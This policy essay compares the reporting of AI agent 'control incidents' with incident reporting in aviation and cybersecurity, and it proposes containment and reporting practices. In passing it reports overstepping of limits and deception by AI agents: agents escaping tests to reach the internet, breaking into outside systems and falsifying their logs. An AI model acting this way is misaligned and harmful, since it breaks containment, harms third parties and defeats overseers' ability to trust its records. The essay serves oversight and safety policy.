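| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents; 2. Get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour; 4. Test and protect the monitoring tools |
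| Respond | 5. Keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit or stop what the agents are doing |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Tell the public |

The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. But in its announcement, NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

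Much of the advice on preparation seems to match what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents used an internal software server to exchange messages and get online. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels and, where possible, reach the network only through a monitored gateway and a strict list of approved destinations. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit badly configured systems often.

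The agencies also want companies to write down the signs of a control incident in advance and to run drills that include reporting. OpenAI's staff had alerts but no category for them. An afternoon's drill in the spring might have exposed that problem.

**Evidence.** Hoefer says developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did. One way to make a log tamper-resistant is to send it straight to a separate machine that the agent can't write to. METR found falsified records in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated, so an ordinary log may contain entries the agent falsified.

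The developer should then look for the root cause and write an after-action report, an account of what happened, how staff responded and what should change. Finding the root cause means asking "why" more than once. OpenAI's agents got online through a server, but they were looking for a route because somebody had given them tasks they couldn't complete. A company that only closed the route would probably see the same behaviour elsewhere. Practice 7 is meant to prevent the mistake OpenAI made when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July after fixing the flaws it knew about, and agents were online again the next day.

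**Affected parties.** A developer should coordinate with the people and organisations its agents have affected, and set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to it. A business that finds an agent on its server could use this channel if it can tell whose agent it is. Hugging Face could not have done so at first, because it noticed an intruder before anyone had connected the break-in with OpenAI. Victims in that position depend on the developer to contact them.

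According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. As written, it covers far more than the state laws do, since a control incident counts even if nobody outside the company notices. None of the three agencies regulates AI developers, which may make developers more willing to confide in them. For the same reason, an official who receives a report can't order the company to stop a training run and has to persuade somebody who can.

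NSA's announcement mentions no specific deadline for reports, and a deadline in a voluntary document would only be a recommendation. A more basic problem is that some of the practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, and each developer judges severity for itself until the agencies produce a common score.

Reports to NIST may also reach people the sender didn't expect. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, is the part of NIST that helped write the practices. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, revealed in November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. People worried about the centre's independence, with some reason, because a technical judgement is less useful if the scientist making it has to consider how the White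 House will react. But news of an incident could reach the president's staff faster this way than through the Commerce Department. A formal route with written records would be just as fast and have fewer of the risks.

Practice 10 is to share information publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published reports on break-ins by their own agents, so the more open companies would need to do little new to follow it.

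### NIST's May workshop

Some of the unfinished work dates back to a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, which had more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving notes for one another that week, but the workshop's participants would not have known about it.

NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It collects participants' views on current practice and on gaps in preparation and response. Areas for future work include improving monitoring and evidence collection, finding ways to share information about incidents, and settling how developers, deployers and users divide responsibilities. NIST also plans to consider updating SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents.

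At the workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, presented its distinction between formal reports and ongoing sharing. NIST's plans allow for both. But sharing depends on trust, and a developer that has just had an embarrassing incident is the least likely to volunteer the details, so relying on sharing for the most important cases seems risky.

The October practices came out before the workshop report and cover some of the same topics, such as evidence. They don't settle who should report when several firms are involved. If Google and the laboratory that tested Gemini had each waited for the other to write to the three victims, neither would have broken a federal rule.

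### Where the practices leave victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection is partly justified, because seven of the ten practices concern what a developer does inside its own organisation, and all ten are voluntary, so a victim can't require a developer to follow any of them.

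In the agencies' defence, they wrote the document for developers, who can best protect potential victims by keeping their agents contained. Victims can also turn to SP 800-61 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the older guidance on which the new practices build. Both can help any organisation deal with an intruder, whether human or not.

This is a decent answer for the first few hours, when a victim needs to close the hole and change its passwords whoever got in. It is less convincing afterwards, when the victim needs to know what the intruder took. If the intruder was a stray agent, the victim could ask the developer, which may have a record of every command, rather than guess as it would have to with an ordinary criminal. Services Australia needed to know which files and credentials OpenAI's agent had retrieved, and the company's first email didn't include this information. A right to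 the relevant logs would have been more useful to the agency than a notice, but only a law or a contract can create that right.

### Bills in Congress

At least two proposals in Congress would make some of this compulsory. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor, quoted by Merken and Scarcella, called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". In September, senators were also considering legislation that would require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm from their systems. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could demand evidence of those steps and judge it against a "duty of care", a legal obligation to be reasonably careful. At the end of November, no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

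The reporting bill has a far lower threshold than the state laws. It could have covered the events of May 2026, when OpenAI's agents accessed the internet against the rules but harmed nobody. However, the bill's term "attempts" is very broad. An agent that tries a blocked website and gives up has arguably attempted to evade a control, so the final wording would need some test of seriousness to avoid large numbers of minor reports.

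Under a duty of care, by contrast, the commerce secretary could ask, even before anything had gone wrong, whether it was reasonable in the same case to give agents access to a server with a route to the internet. The secretary might never hear of a particular escape, however, because a duty of care does not itself require developers to report incidents.

A duty to report would work better alongside a duty of reasonable care. A company that must report whatever it discovers has a reason to look less hard. If it also had to take reasonable care, poor monitoring could itself be a violation, and the company would gain much less from not looking.

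### What a demand without a statute can achieve

Until Congress acts, the government has to rely on pressure, and it has plenty of ways to apply it. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael promised to use a range of executive tools against companies that don't cooperate. The threat is credible because in June a single export-control letter led Anthropic to switch off its two best models.

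Export controls are also a clumsy threat, because they restrict who may use a model but don't produce logs or help a victim learn which passwords to change. Shutting off a product with millions of users would be far out of proportion to a late emailed report, so companies may reasonably doubt that the government would do it unless a company openly defied it.

Promises can acquire some legal force. If a company advertises that it follows the Accord or the ten practices and secretly ignores them, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is also a crime, even in a voluntary report. An honest mistake is not a crime, but a cautious lawyer might still advise waiting until every fact is certain, which is why OpenAI took four weeks to write to Australia.

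Anthropic's October disclosure is poor evidence that the demand works, because it came before the task force made the demand. Better evidence would be a company reporting an incident because of the demand after planning to keep it quiet. Pressure should work fairly well when a company expects the victim or a journalist to expose the incident anyway. It is weakest when an agent strays inside a developer's own network, because officials can punish a failure to report only if they learn of the incident from someone else.

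## How aviation collects and uses incident reports

When two aircraft nearly collide, the authorities can learn of it from either crew, the air traffic controller or the radar recording, so they depend much less on one company's candour than officials who deal with AI do. Aviation also divides incident reporting among three systems, which differ in who reports, who receives the report, and what the reporter risks.

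| System | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notice and investigation (Annex 13; the NTSB in the US) | Airlines and other operators, then governments | Accidents and serious incidents | An independent investigator | Immediately |
| Voluntary confidential reporting (ASRS in the US) | Anyone involved in aviation | Hazards and mistakes short of an accident or a crime | NASA | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection |
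| Compulsory occurrence reporting (EU Regulation 376/2014) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and their employers | Listed events that could endanger safety | The national aviation authority | 72 hours, then 72 more for the employer |

### Investigators who cannot punish

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains Annex 13, the part of the international civil aviation treaty that covers accidents. An accident is, roughly, a flight on which someone dies or is seriously injured, or on which the aircraft is badly damaged or disappears. A serious incident is an incident that very nearly became an accident.

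The country where the accident happened must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft "with a minimum of delay". It must also investigate, and the others may send representatives. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and Annex 13 expressly rules out apportioning blame or liability. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible.

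Governments often miss the later deadline. The safety charity Flight Safety Foundation, quoted by Airways, found final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and for about 41% of the fatal ones. Some of those accidents were recent enough that investigators could reasonably still be working on them, but that can't explain most of the missing reports.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and it can take custody of wreckage and flight recorders and compel people to produce records. Airlines and manufacturers with useful technical knowledge may join an investigation as "parties", but their lawyers and insurers may not. The NTSB decides the probable cause without the parties. METR, by contrast, investigated the Hugging Face break-in largely on OpenAI's terms.

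The NTSB can't write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. Congress keeps the two agencies separate because the investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. For example, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) listed the FAA's placement of a helicopter route near a runway approach first among the causes of a crash that killed 67 people.

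Such a finding has no legal force, even though it sounds like blame. Federal law bars the Board's accident reports from evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply this bar to the report containing its analysis and probable cause, but let courts admit the investigators' separate factual reports. A bereaved family can therefore use a helicopter's measured altitude as evidence, but has to prove negligence with its own experts. A company that cooperates still takes a risk, since the facts alone may be damning. The bar also does not protect anyone facing a criminal charge, because it covers only civil suits for damages.

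The NTSB brings about change mainly through safety recommendations. When it sends one to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all. The reply must give a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board then publicly grades the response. The department is free to refuse, and the only consequences are some embarrassment and a written record that people can quote after a later crash.

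### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew (Francis, 2025, *The Legacy of TWA Flight 514*).

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) identifies the airline as United. The incident was reported, and United warned its own pilots. But according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. TWA's pilots, who were flying the same approach, had not received it.

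Flight Safety Foundation writes that about five months after the crash, the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report problems directly to the agency. But a pilot who reported misreading a clearance would be confessing to the same agency that could suspend the pilot's licence. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, and asked NASA to run it. NASA had aviation researchers and no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, funded by the FAA.

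### Following a report through NASA

Suppose an airline captain misreads an instruction and descends 500 feet too far. A controller notices, nobody gets hurt, and the captain decides to report it.

The captain fills in a form, which takes about half an hour, and sends it to NASA. An identification strip at the top has the captain's name and address. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If it reveals a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, they can send an alert, without the captain's name, to whoever can fix it.

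The analysts group reports about the same event, so they may put the controller's report with the captain's. They select some reports for detailed analysis and may telephone the captain to clarify a point. Then they remove anything that could identify the captain, return the strip as proof of submission, and destroy the original, so nobody at NASA can look up who sent it. The coded report goes into a public database.

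The strip matters if the FAA hears about the descent from the controller and opens a case. The FAA can't use the captain's report as evidence, but it can use the radar recording and may still find that the captain broke a rule. It will waive the fine or licence suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the captain in violation during the previous five years
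- the captain can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the captain knew or should have known about it

This promise gives reporters only limited protection. A captain who receives the waiver once still has a violation on record and probably can't receive another for five years. Confidentiality also has exceptions, because NASA passes information about accidents and crimes to the authorities. The waiver binds the FAA, so it doesn't stop anyone from suing.

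ASRS averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a slow month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Just over half of the reports came from airline and air taxi pilots.

Most of these people did not write to NASA directly. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them (85%) from their own reporting schemes. The employer therefore usually receives the report first, and pilots presumably accept this because the airline's scheme has its own protections. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

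NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. It also does not verify the reports, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*, so a database entry is one person's account of what happened.

### What the European Union makes compulsory

Voluntary reporting misses events that people choose not to report. EU Regulation 376/2014 therefore requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff to report listed types of occurrence, such as a near collision or a serious technical fault. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their employer must then notify the national authority within 72 hours of learning about it.

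The employer must also analyse what happened. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. By comparison, California's AI law requires a short description of a critical safety incident but does not require any later analysis.

A duty to report your own mistakes would be unpopular without some protection. Under the Regulation, authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report, and employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. European regulators call this balance "just culture". People can still voluntarily report anything that isn't on the mandatory list.

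The United States also requires occurrence reports, but its main scheme puts the duty on air traffic controllers. By the end of their shift, they must report events such as a suspected loss of the required distance between aircraft.

Switzerland applies the EU rules, and its aviation regulator, FOCA, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025. Reports have increased since 2019, but FOCA attributes the rise mainly to a better reporting culture, so it does not necessarily mean that flying has become more dangerous.

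### Whether reporting prevents accidents

The best evidence that reporting works is a long list of hazards fixed after someone reported them. After one ASRS alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and began correcting them. ASRS reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

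These cases show that reports lead to repairs, but not how many crashes the repairs prevented, a number NASA's own anniversary newsletter calls "unknowable".

The overall safety record doesn't show how much incident reporting has helped, either. Airlines had 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also got better engines, simulators and warning devices over those decades. The Flight Safety Foundation's president credits terrain warning systems with much of the decline in fatal accidents. Regulators began requiring an early version of those systems on large airliners after the TWA 514 crash, which also led to the incident reporting system, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate.

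Even without that problem, fatal accidents are now so rare that chance hides most changes in the underlying rate. If accidents happened independently and averaged eight a year, about one year in five would have fewer than five or more than eleven by chance alone. If a new reporting scheme cut the average to seven, distinguishing that improvement from chance by the usual statistical standard would take roughly 60 years of data from before the change and 60 years from after it.

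The number of reported incidents can rise while flying gets safer, because a successful scheme attracts more reports. This is a problem for researchers who might prefer to count incidents because they are more common than accidents. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on how often something appears in the database. ACSF (2026), a safety body for charter operators, says its own reports are good for directing attention to where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much the risk has changed.

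Reporting still seems very likely to help. If TWA's crew had read about United's near miss, they would have known which misunderstanding to avoid. But a warning helps only if it reaches people who can use it and they act on it, and near Washington that did not happen for years.

### The close calls near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The jet was landing on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that ran under the approach.

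The danger was in the FAA's own data. The NTSB's final report covers 944,179 commercial flights into or out of the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. That is about one operation in 11,000. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004% for these closest cases, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.)

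The counts come from radar and don't show whether a helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight and had accepted responsibility for avoiding it, which was normal and legal there. Most of the 15,214 encounters may have been uneventful, so news reports were misleading when they made the figure sound like 15,000 near disasters, as they often did. The 85 are much harder to dismiss, and they occurred about twice a month.

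People had also filed reports, though not many of them:

| Source | Period | All reports concerning the airport | Reports of airplanes and helicopters coming close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 |
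| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | Not stated | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

(The two 85s are a coincidence.) Pilots filed about 1.5 such reports a month, not far below the rate of the closest radar encounters, although the published figures don't show whether the reports and the radar encounters were the same events. The warnings were still easy to miss, because only about one in 1,900 of the controllers' compulsory reports was about a helicopter and an airplane.

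One ASRS report from April 2024, nine months before the collision, could hardly have been clearer. An airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had never mentioned, and wrote, "Need to have better separation for DCA traffic". (DCA is the airport's code.)

Counts of collision alerts made Reagan National Airport look safer than it was. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems close, and safety analysts count these alerts. Reagan National had 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system suppresses the alerts when a landing aircraft is below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms, so the count missed conflicts close to the runway. A milder warning still works at low altitude, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record it for later analysis.

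Several organisations reviewed safety data and missed the risk. Neither PSA, the airline involved, nor the pilots' union had identified a heightened danger from helicopters. A controllers' union that helped review voluntary reports said these had not revealed one either. The Army had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data for safety, because the Pentagon had required one but not funded it. FAA data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

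Confidentiality had a drawback here too, because even the NTSB's investigators received only general summaries of the voluntary reports that airlines and controllers share through a protected programme. Protecting reports persuades people to file them, but it can also make it harder for outsiders to notice what the reports have in common.

After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, controllers formed a working group, which recommended moving or removing Route 4. The FAA did neither, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA's rules also required an annual review of helicopter routes, but it could produce no record of one. A review would not have needed incident data, because the charts and the normal landing path were enough to work out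 that a helicopter at its permitted height could pass about 75 feet below an airliner.

NTSB member Michael Graham said he was "just amazed about the amount of data" the FAA had, and that nobody seemed to be doing anything with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Hindsight makes the warning signs look easier to spot than they were, for the reasons Wohlstetter gave about Pearl Harbor, but the controllers had picked out the right signal and proposed the right remedy beforehand. More reports would probably not have helped much. The FAA needed someone whose job was to combine the data and who had the authority to close the route.

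The NTSB's recommendations have had mixed results since the crash. On 11 March 2025 the Board urgently asked the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever the conflicting runway was in use, and three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts altogether. The final report made 33 more recommendations to the FAA, and by September 2026 the Board had judged 11 of the 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). A House bill would address the notification and analysis of close encounters, but in July the Board was still pressing lawmakers to reconcile competing House and Senate measures (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

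In November 2026 a committee of the National Academies, which advises the government on science, found that some of the hazards remained. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported the committee's finding that controllers had assigned helicopters no altitudes over four days of operations that month. The FAA had added "should" before each altitude on the helicopter chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitude optional, but an agreement with the Army still treated the altitudes as binding. National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* faults the FAA for often correcting breaches of procedure without asking what conditions had allowed the hazard to develop.

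### How far AI resembles aviation

Aviation's reports are useful partly because flights are alike. Thousands of crews fly the same approach in the same types of aircraft, so a misunderstanding in October can recur in December. AI systems also run in large numbers, and OpenAI alone had billions of past runs to search, but their tasks vary more. Developers also replace their models within months, so a report about one model may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

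Investigators can't repeat the flight of TWA 514, but an AI developer that has kept the model and the test environment can run the same task a thousand times and count how often the agents misbehave. It could then change one condition and count again, which would give it much stronger evidence about causes than aviation investigators usually get.

Aviation has more settled terms for incidents than AI does. The FAA defines a near midair collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other, or any encounter that a crew member reports as a collision hazard. ASRS analysts classify causes using a standard list developed over decades. US agencies defined an AI control incident only in October 2026, and they left each developer to decide what counts as significant. Investigators also know less about why AI systems fail. METR could read the agents' reasoning but could not explain why many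 of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped early.

Removing names protects a pilot because there are so many pilots and airlines. The shared US data programme had more than 250 participants in 2024, including 45 airlines. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone reading an anonymous report that "agents left a test and broke into a site for sharing models" would have known which company was involved. Anonymity could work better for the many businesses that use agents built on those models. Having few developers makes it easier to spread a warning, since one meeting could include all of them. But they are direct rivals, and a detailed account of a failure may show competitors how a company trains its models.

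The ASRS bargain depends on licences. Because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, it can offer not to do so in exchange for a report. AI engineers don't need a government licence, so a regulator has no equivalent penalty to waive. They are more likely to fear being fired, sued or accused of breaching a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator's promise would not remove those fears by itself. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to help other crews avoid a mistake, because they may be on board when somebody repeats it.

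Aviation and AI differ most in who holds the evidence. At Reagan National, radar tracked both aircraft whether or not anyone filed a report, so the FAA had the data even though it failed to use it. Governments have nothing like radar for AI agents. The logs are on the developer's machines, and in the Hugging Face case the agents had falsified some of them.

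## How cybersecurity incidents are reported

Cybersecurity is a closer model for AI than aviation is, because governments have no equivalent of radar for detecting computer break-ins or AI incidents. One large difference is that cyber rules mostly require the victim of a break-in to report it, whereas in several of the 2026 incidents the developer whose agent broke in knew far more than the victim did.

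### Four reasons to want a report

Suppose criminals get into a water company through a flaw in its remote-access software. They copy its customers' details and lock its billing system.

When hackers attack a water company through its software, other water companies that use the same software need a warning within hours. The warning can be short. It should name the product and describe the signs of an attack, but it needn't identify the victim. It should go to an agency that can pass it on quickly.

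The company may want same-day technical help from that agency or the police. Its customers need to know whose details the criminals took, but that can take weeks to work out, and an inaccurate notice is of little use to anyone.

Investors want to know what a break-in will cost, but any figure given in the first few hours would be a guess. They also need to hear the news at the same time, because a shareholder who heard early could sell shares to one who hadn't.

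To hold a company accountable for an incident, a regulator or court needs the root cause and a record of what managers knew, which usually take months to establish. Seeking accountability also interferes with the other purposes of reporting, because companies that fear liability send their first warning later and make it vaguer.

No single report could do all of this well, so it's not surprising that the rules have multiplied. These are the main ones:

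| Rule | Who tells whom | Clock | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, 2022) | Critical infrastructure firms tell CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom payment | Not in force; final rule under White House review |
| US banking rule | Banks tell their regulators | 36 hours | In force |
| SEC rule (US, 2023) | Listed companies tell the public | 4 business days from finding the incident material | In force; banks want it gone |
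| NIS2 (EU, 2022) | Important organisations tell a national authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | In force through national laws |
| Information-sharing law (US, 2015) | Companies tell the government or each other, voluntarily | None | In force until 11 December 2026 |

### The 72-hour rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Until then, the government had relied on companies to report incidents voluntarily. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the law responded to concerns after two major attacks. In one, spies got into federal agencies through a tampered update from the software firm SolarWinds. In the other, a ransomware gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line.

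Under the Act, a covered company must report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The shorter deadline makes sense because a company already knows when it has paid a ransom, and the money gets harder to trace each day.

None of this is binding yet. Congress left the details to CISA, which published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there in late November. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the text isn't public, so companies don't know how much CISA has changed the rule's scope or reporting triggers. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting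 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

The delay is partly due to the size of the proposal. CISA estimated in 2024 that it would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years, at a cost to industry and government of $2.6 billion, or roughly $12,000 a report. This is not directly comparable to NASA's $24 for an aviation report, because NASA's figure leaves out the reporter's costs and a large part of CISA's is the cost of companies reading the rule. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and a better fit with other federal rules.

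Under the Act, regulators generally can't use a CIRCIA report to take action against the company that sent it, and the report is exempt from the public-records law. If a company fails to report, CISA can request the information and then subpoena it, and may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. A company that doesn't report therefore risks losing a protection it could have had by filing a report. But the protection covers only the report, so a regulator that learns the same facts elsewhere can still act on them.

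### Telling investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to publicly disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies generally have four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material, but the Attorney General can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety (SEC, 2023).

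The four-day period starts with the company's own decision, which it must make without unreasonable delay. Weeks can still pass between the break-in and that decision without anyone violating the rule. The notice covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the business. It can leave out technical details that would interfere with the response, so it's of limited use to another company trying to find the same intruder.

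In April 2026, five finance associations asked the SEC to rescind its cyberattack rule or narrow it sharply, the law blog freewritings.law reported. The same groups want Congress to keep the confidential sharing law, according to Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. If the SEC and Congress both agreed, regulators would still hear about a hack at a bank, but its shareholders might not.

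The banks have an obvious interest in this, but public deadlines do have a drawback. In November 2023 a ransomware gang called ALPHV complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. The gang was mistaken, because the rule didn't take effect until the following month. Still, an extortionist can use a public disclosure deadline to threaten a company in a way that a confidential reporting deadline doesn't allow.

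Banks must also tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. Another article by Pape (2026), *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, explains that the regulators have said they will tell banks about data breaches at the regulators themselves within 72 hours, but in a memo that nobody can enforce.

### Europe's three steps

The EU's NIS2 directive spreads the work over three reports. It covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. After becoming aware of a significant incident, an organisation must send:

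1. An early warning within 24 hours. This need only indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. A notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of how bad the incident is and any technical signs that others could look for.
3. A final report within a month of the notification, with the likely root cause and what the organisation has done about it. If the incident is still going on, a progress report is due instead and the final one follows later.

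The reports go to a national response team or authority. It should reply to the early warning within 24 hours if it can, with advice if the victim wants any. Reporting an incident doesn't in itself increase the victim's liability.

The early warning removes the usual excuse for delay, because nobody expects it to be complete. On a NIS2 timetable OpenAI would have owed Australia a few lines within a day of discovering the Medicare intrusion, instead of waiting four weeks. (NIS2 would not actually have applied to OpenAI in that case, even in Europe, since the duty falls on the organisation whose service suffers the incident.)

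EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline. A company that operates in several EU countries may still have to report the same incident several times. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single reporting portal.

### A sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as the address an intruder connects from, with the government and with each other. It protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, and exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public-records requests.

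The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that Congress made the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry. This helped companies that had kept sharing information during the lapses, though they couldn't have counted on it at the time.

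Hardly anyone in the dispute opposes the cyber threat-sharing law itself. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Industry groups want the law extended to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

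Companies have mostly kept sharing threat information even when their legal protection was uncertain. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share this information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that weren't sharing yet. Liability protection may therefore matter more for getting companies to start sharing than for keeping them sharing. If so, uncertain protection could be a particular problem for AI, where sharing is only just starting.

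The law's wording also fits AI poorly. It plainly covers an intruder's address, which is a sign of a threat, but may not cover an account of how a developer's training rewarded an agent for cheating. Daniel thinks the current definitions could stretch to cover much of what is needed for AI but would benefit from an update. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, relayed experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reports.

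### The Cyber Safety Review Board

None of these rules produces an independent account of what went wrong. For a while, the United States had a body to provide one, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden created it by executive order in May 2021 and modeled it on the NTSB, which investigates aviation accidents. The board was a part-time panel within the Department of Homeland Security, made up of federal officials and people from industry.

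The Cyber Safety Review Board's best work was its review of a breach at Microsoft. In the spring of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw let them use it to open government mailboxes too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that it paid extra for.

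The Board reported in the spring of 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation in September 2023 of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft had admitted the inaccuracy to the Board by November, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

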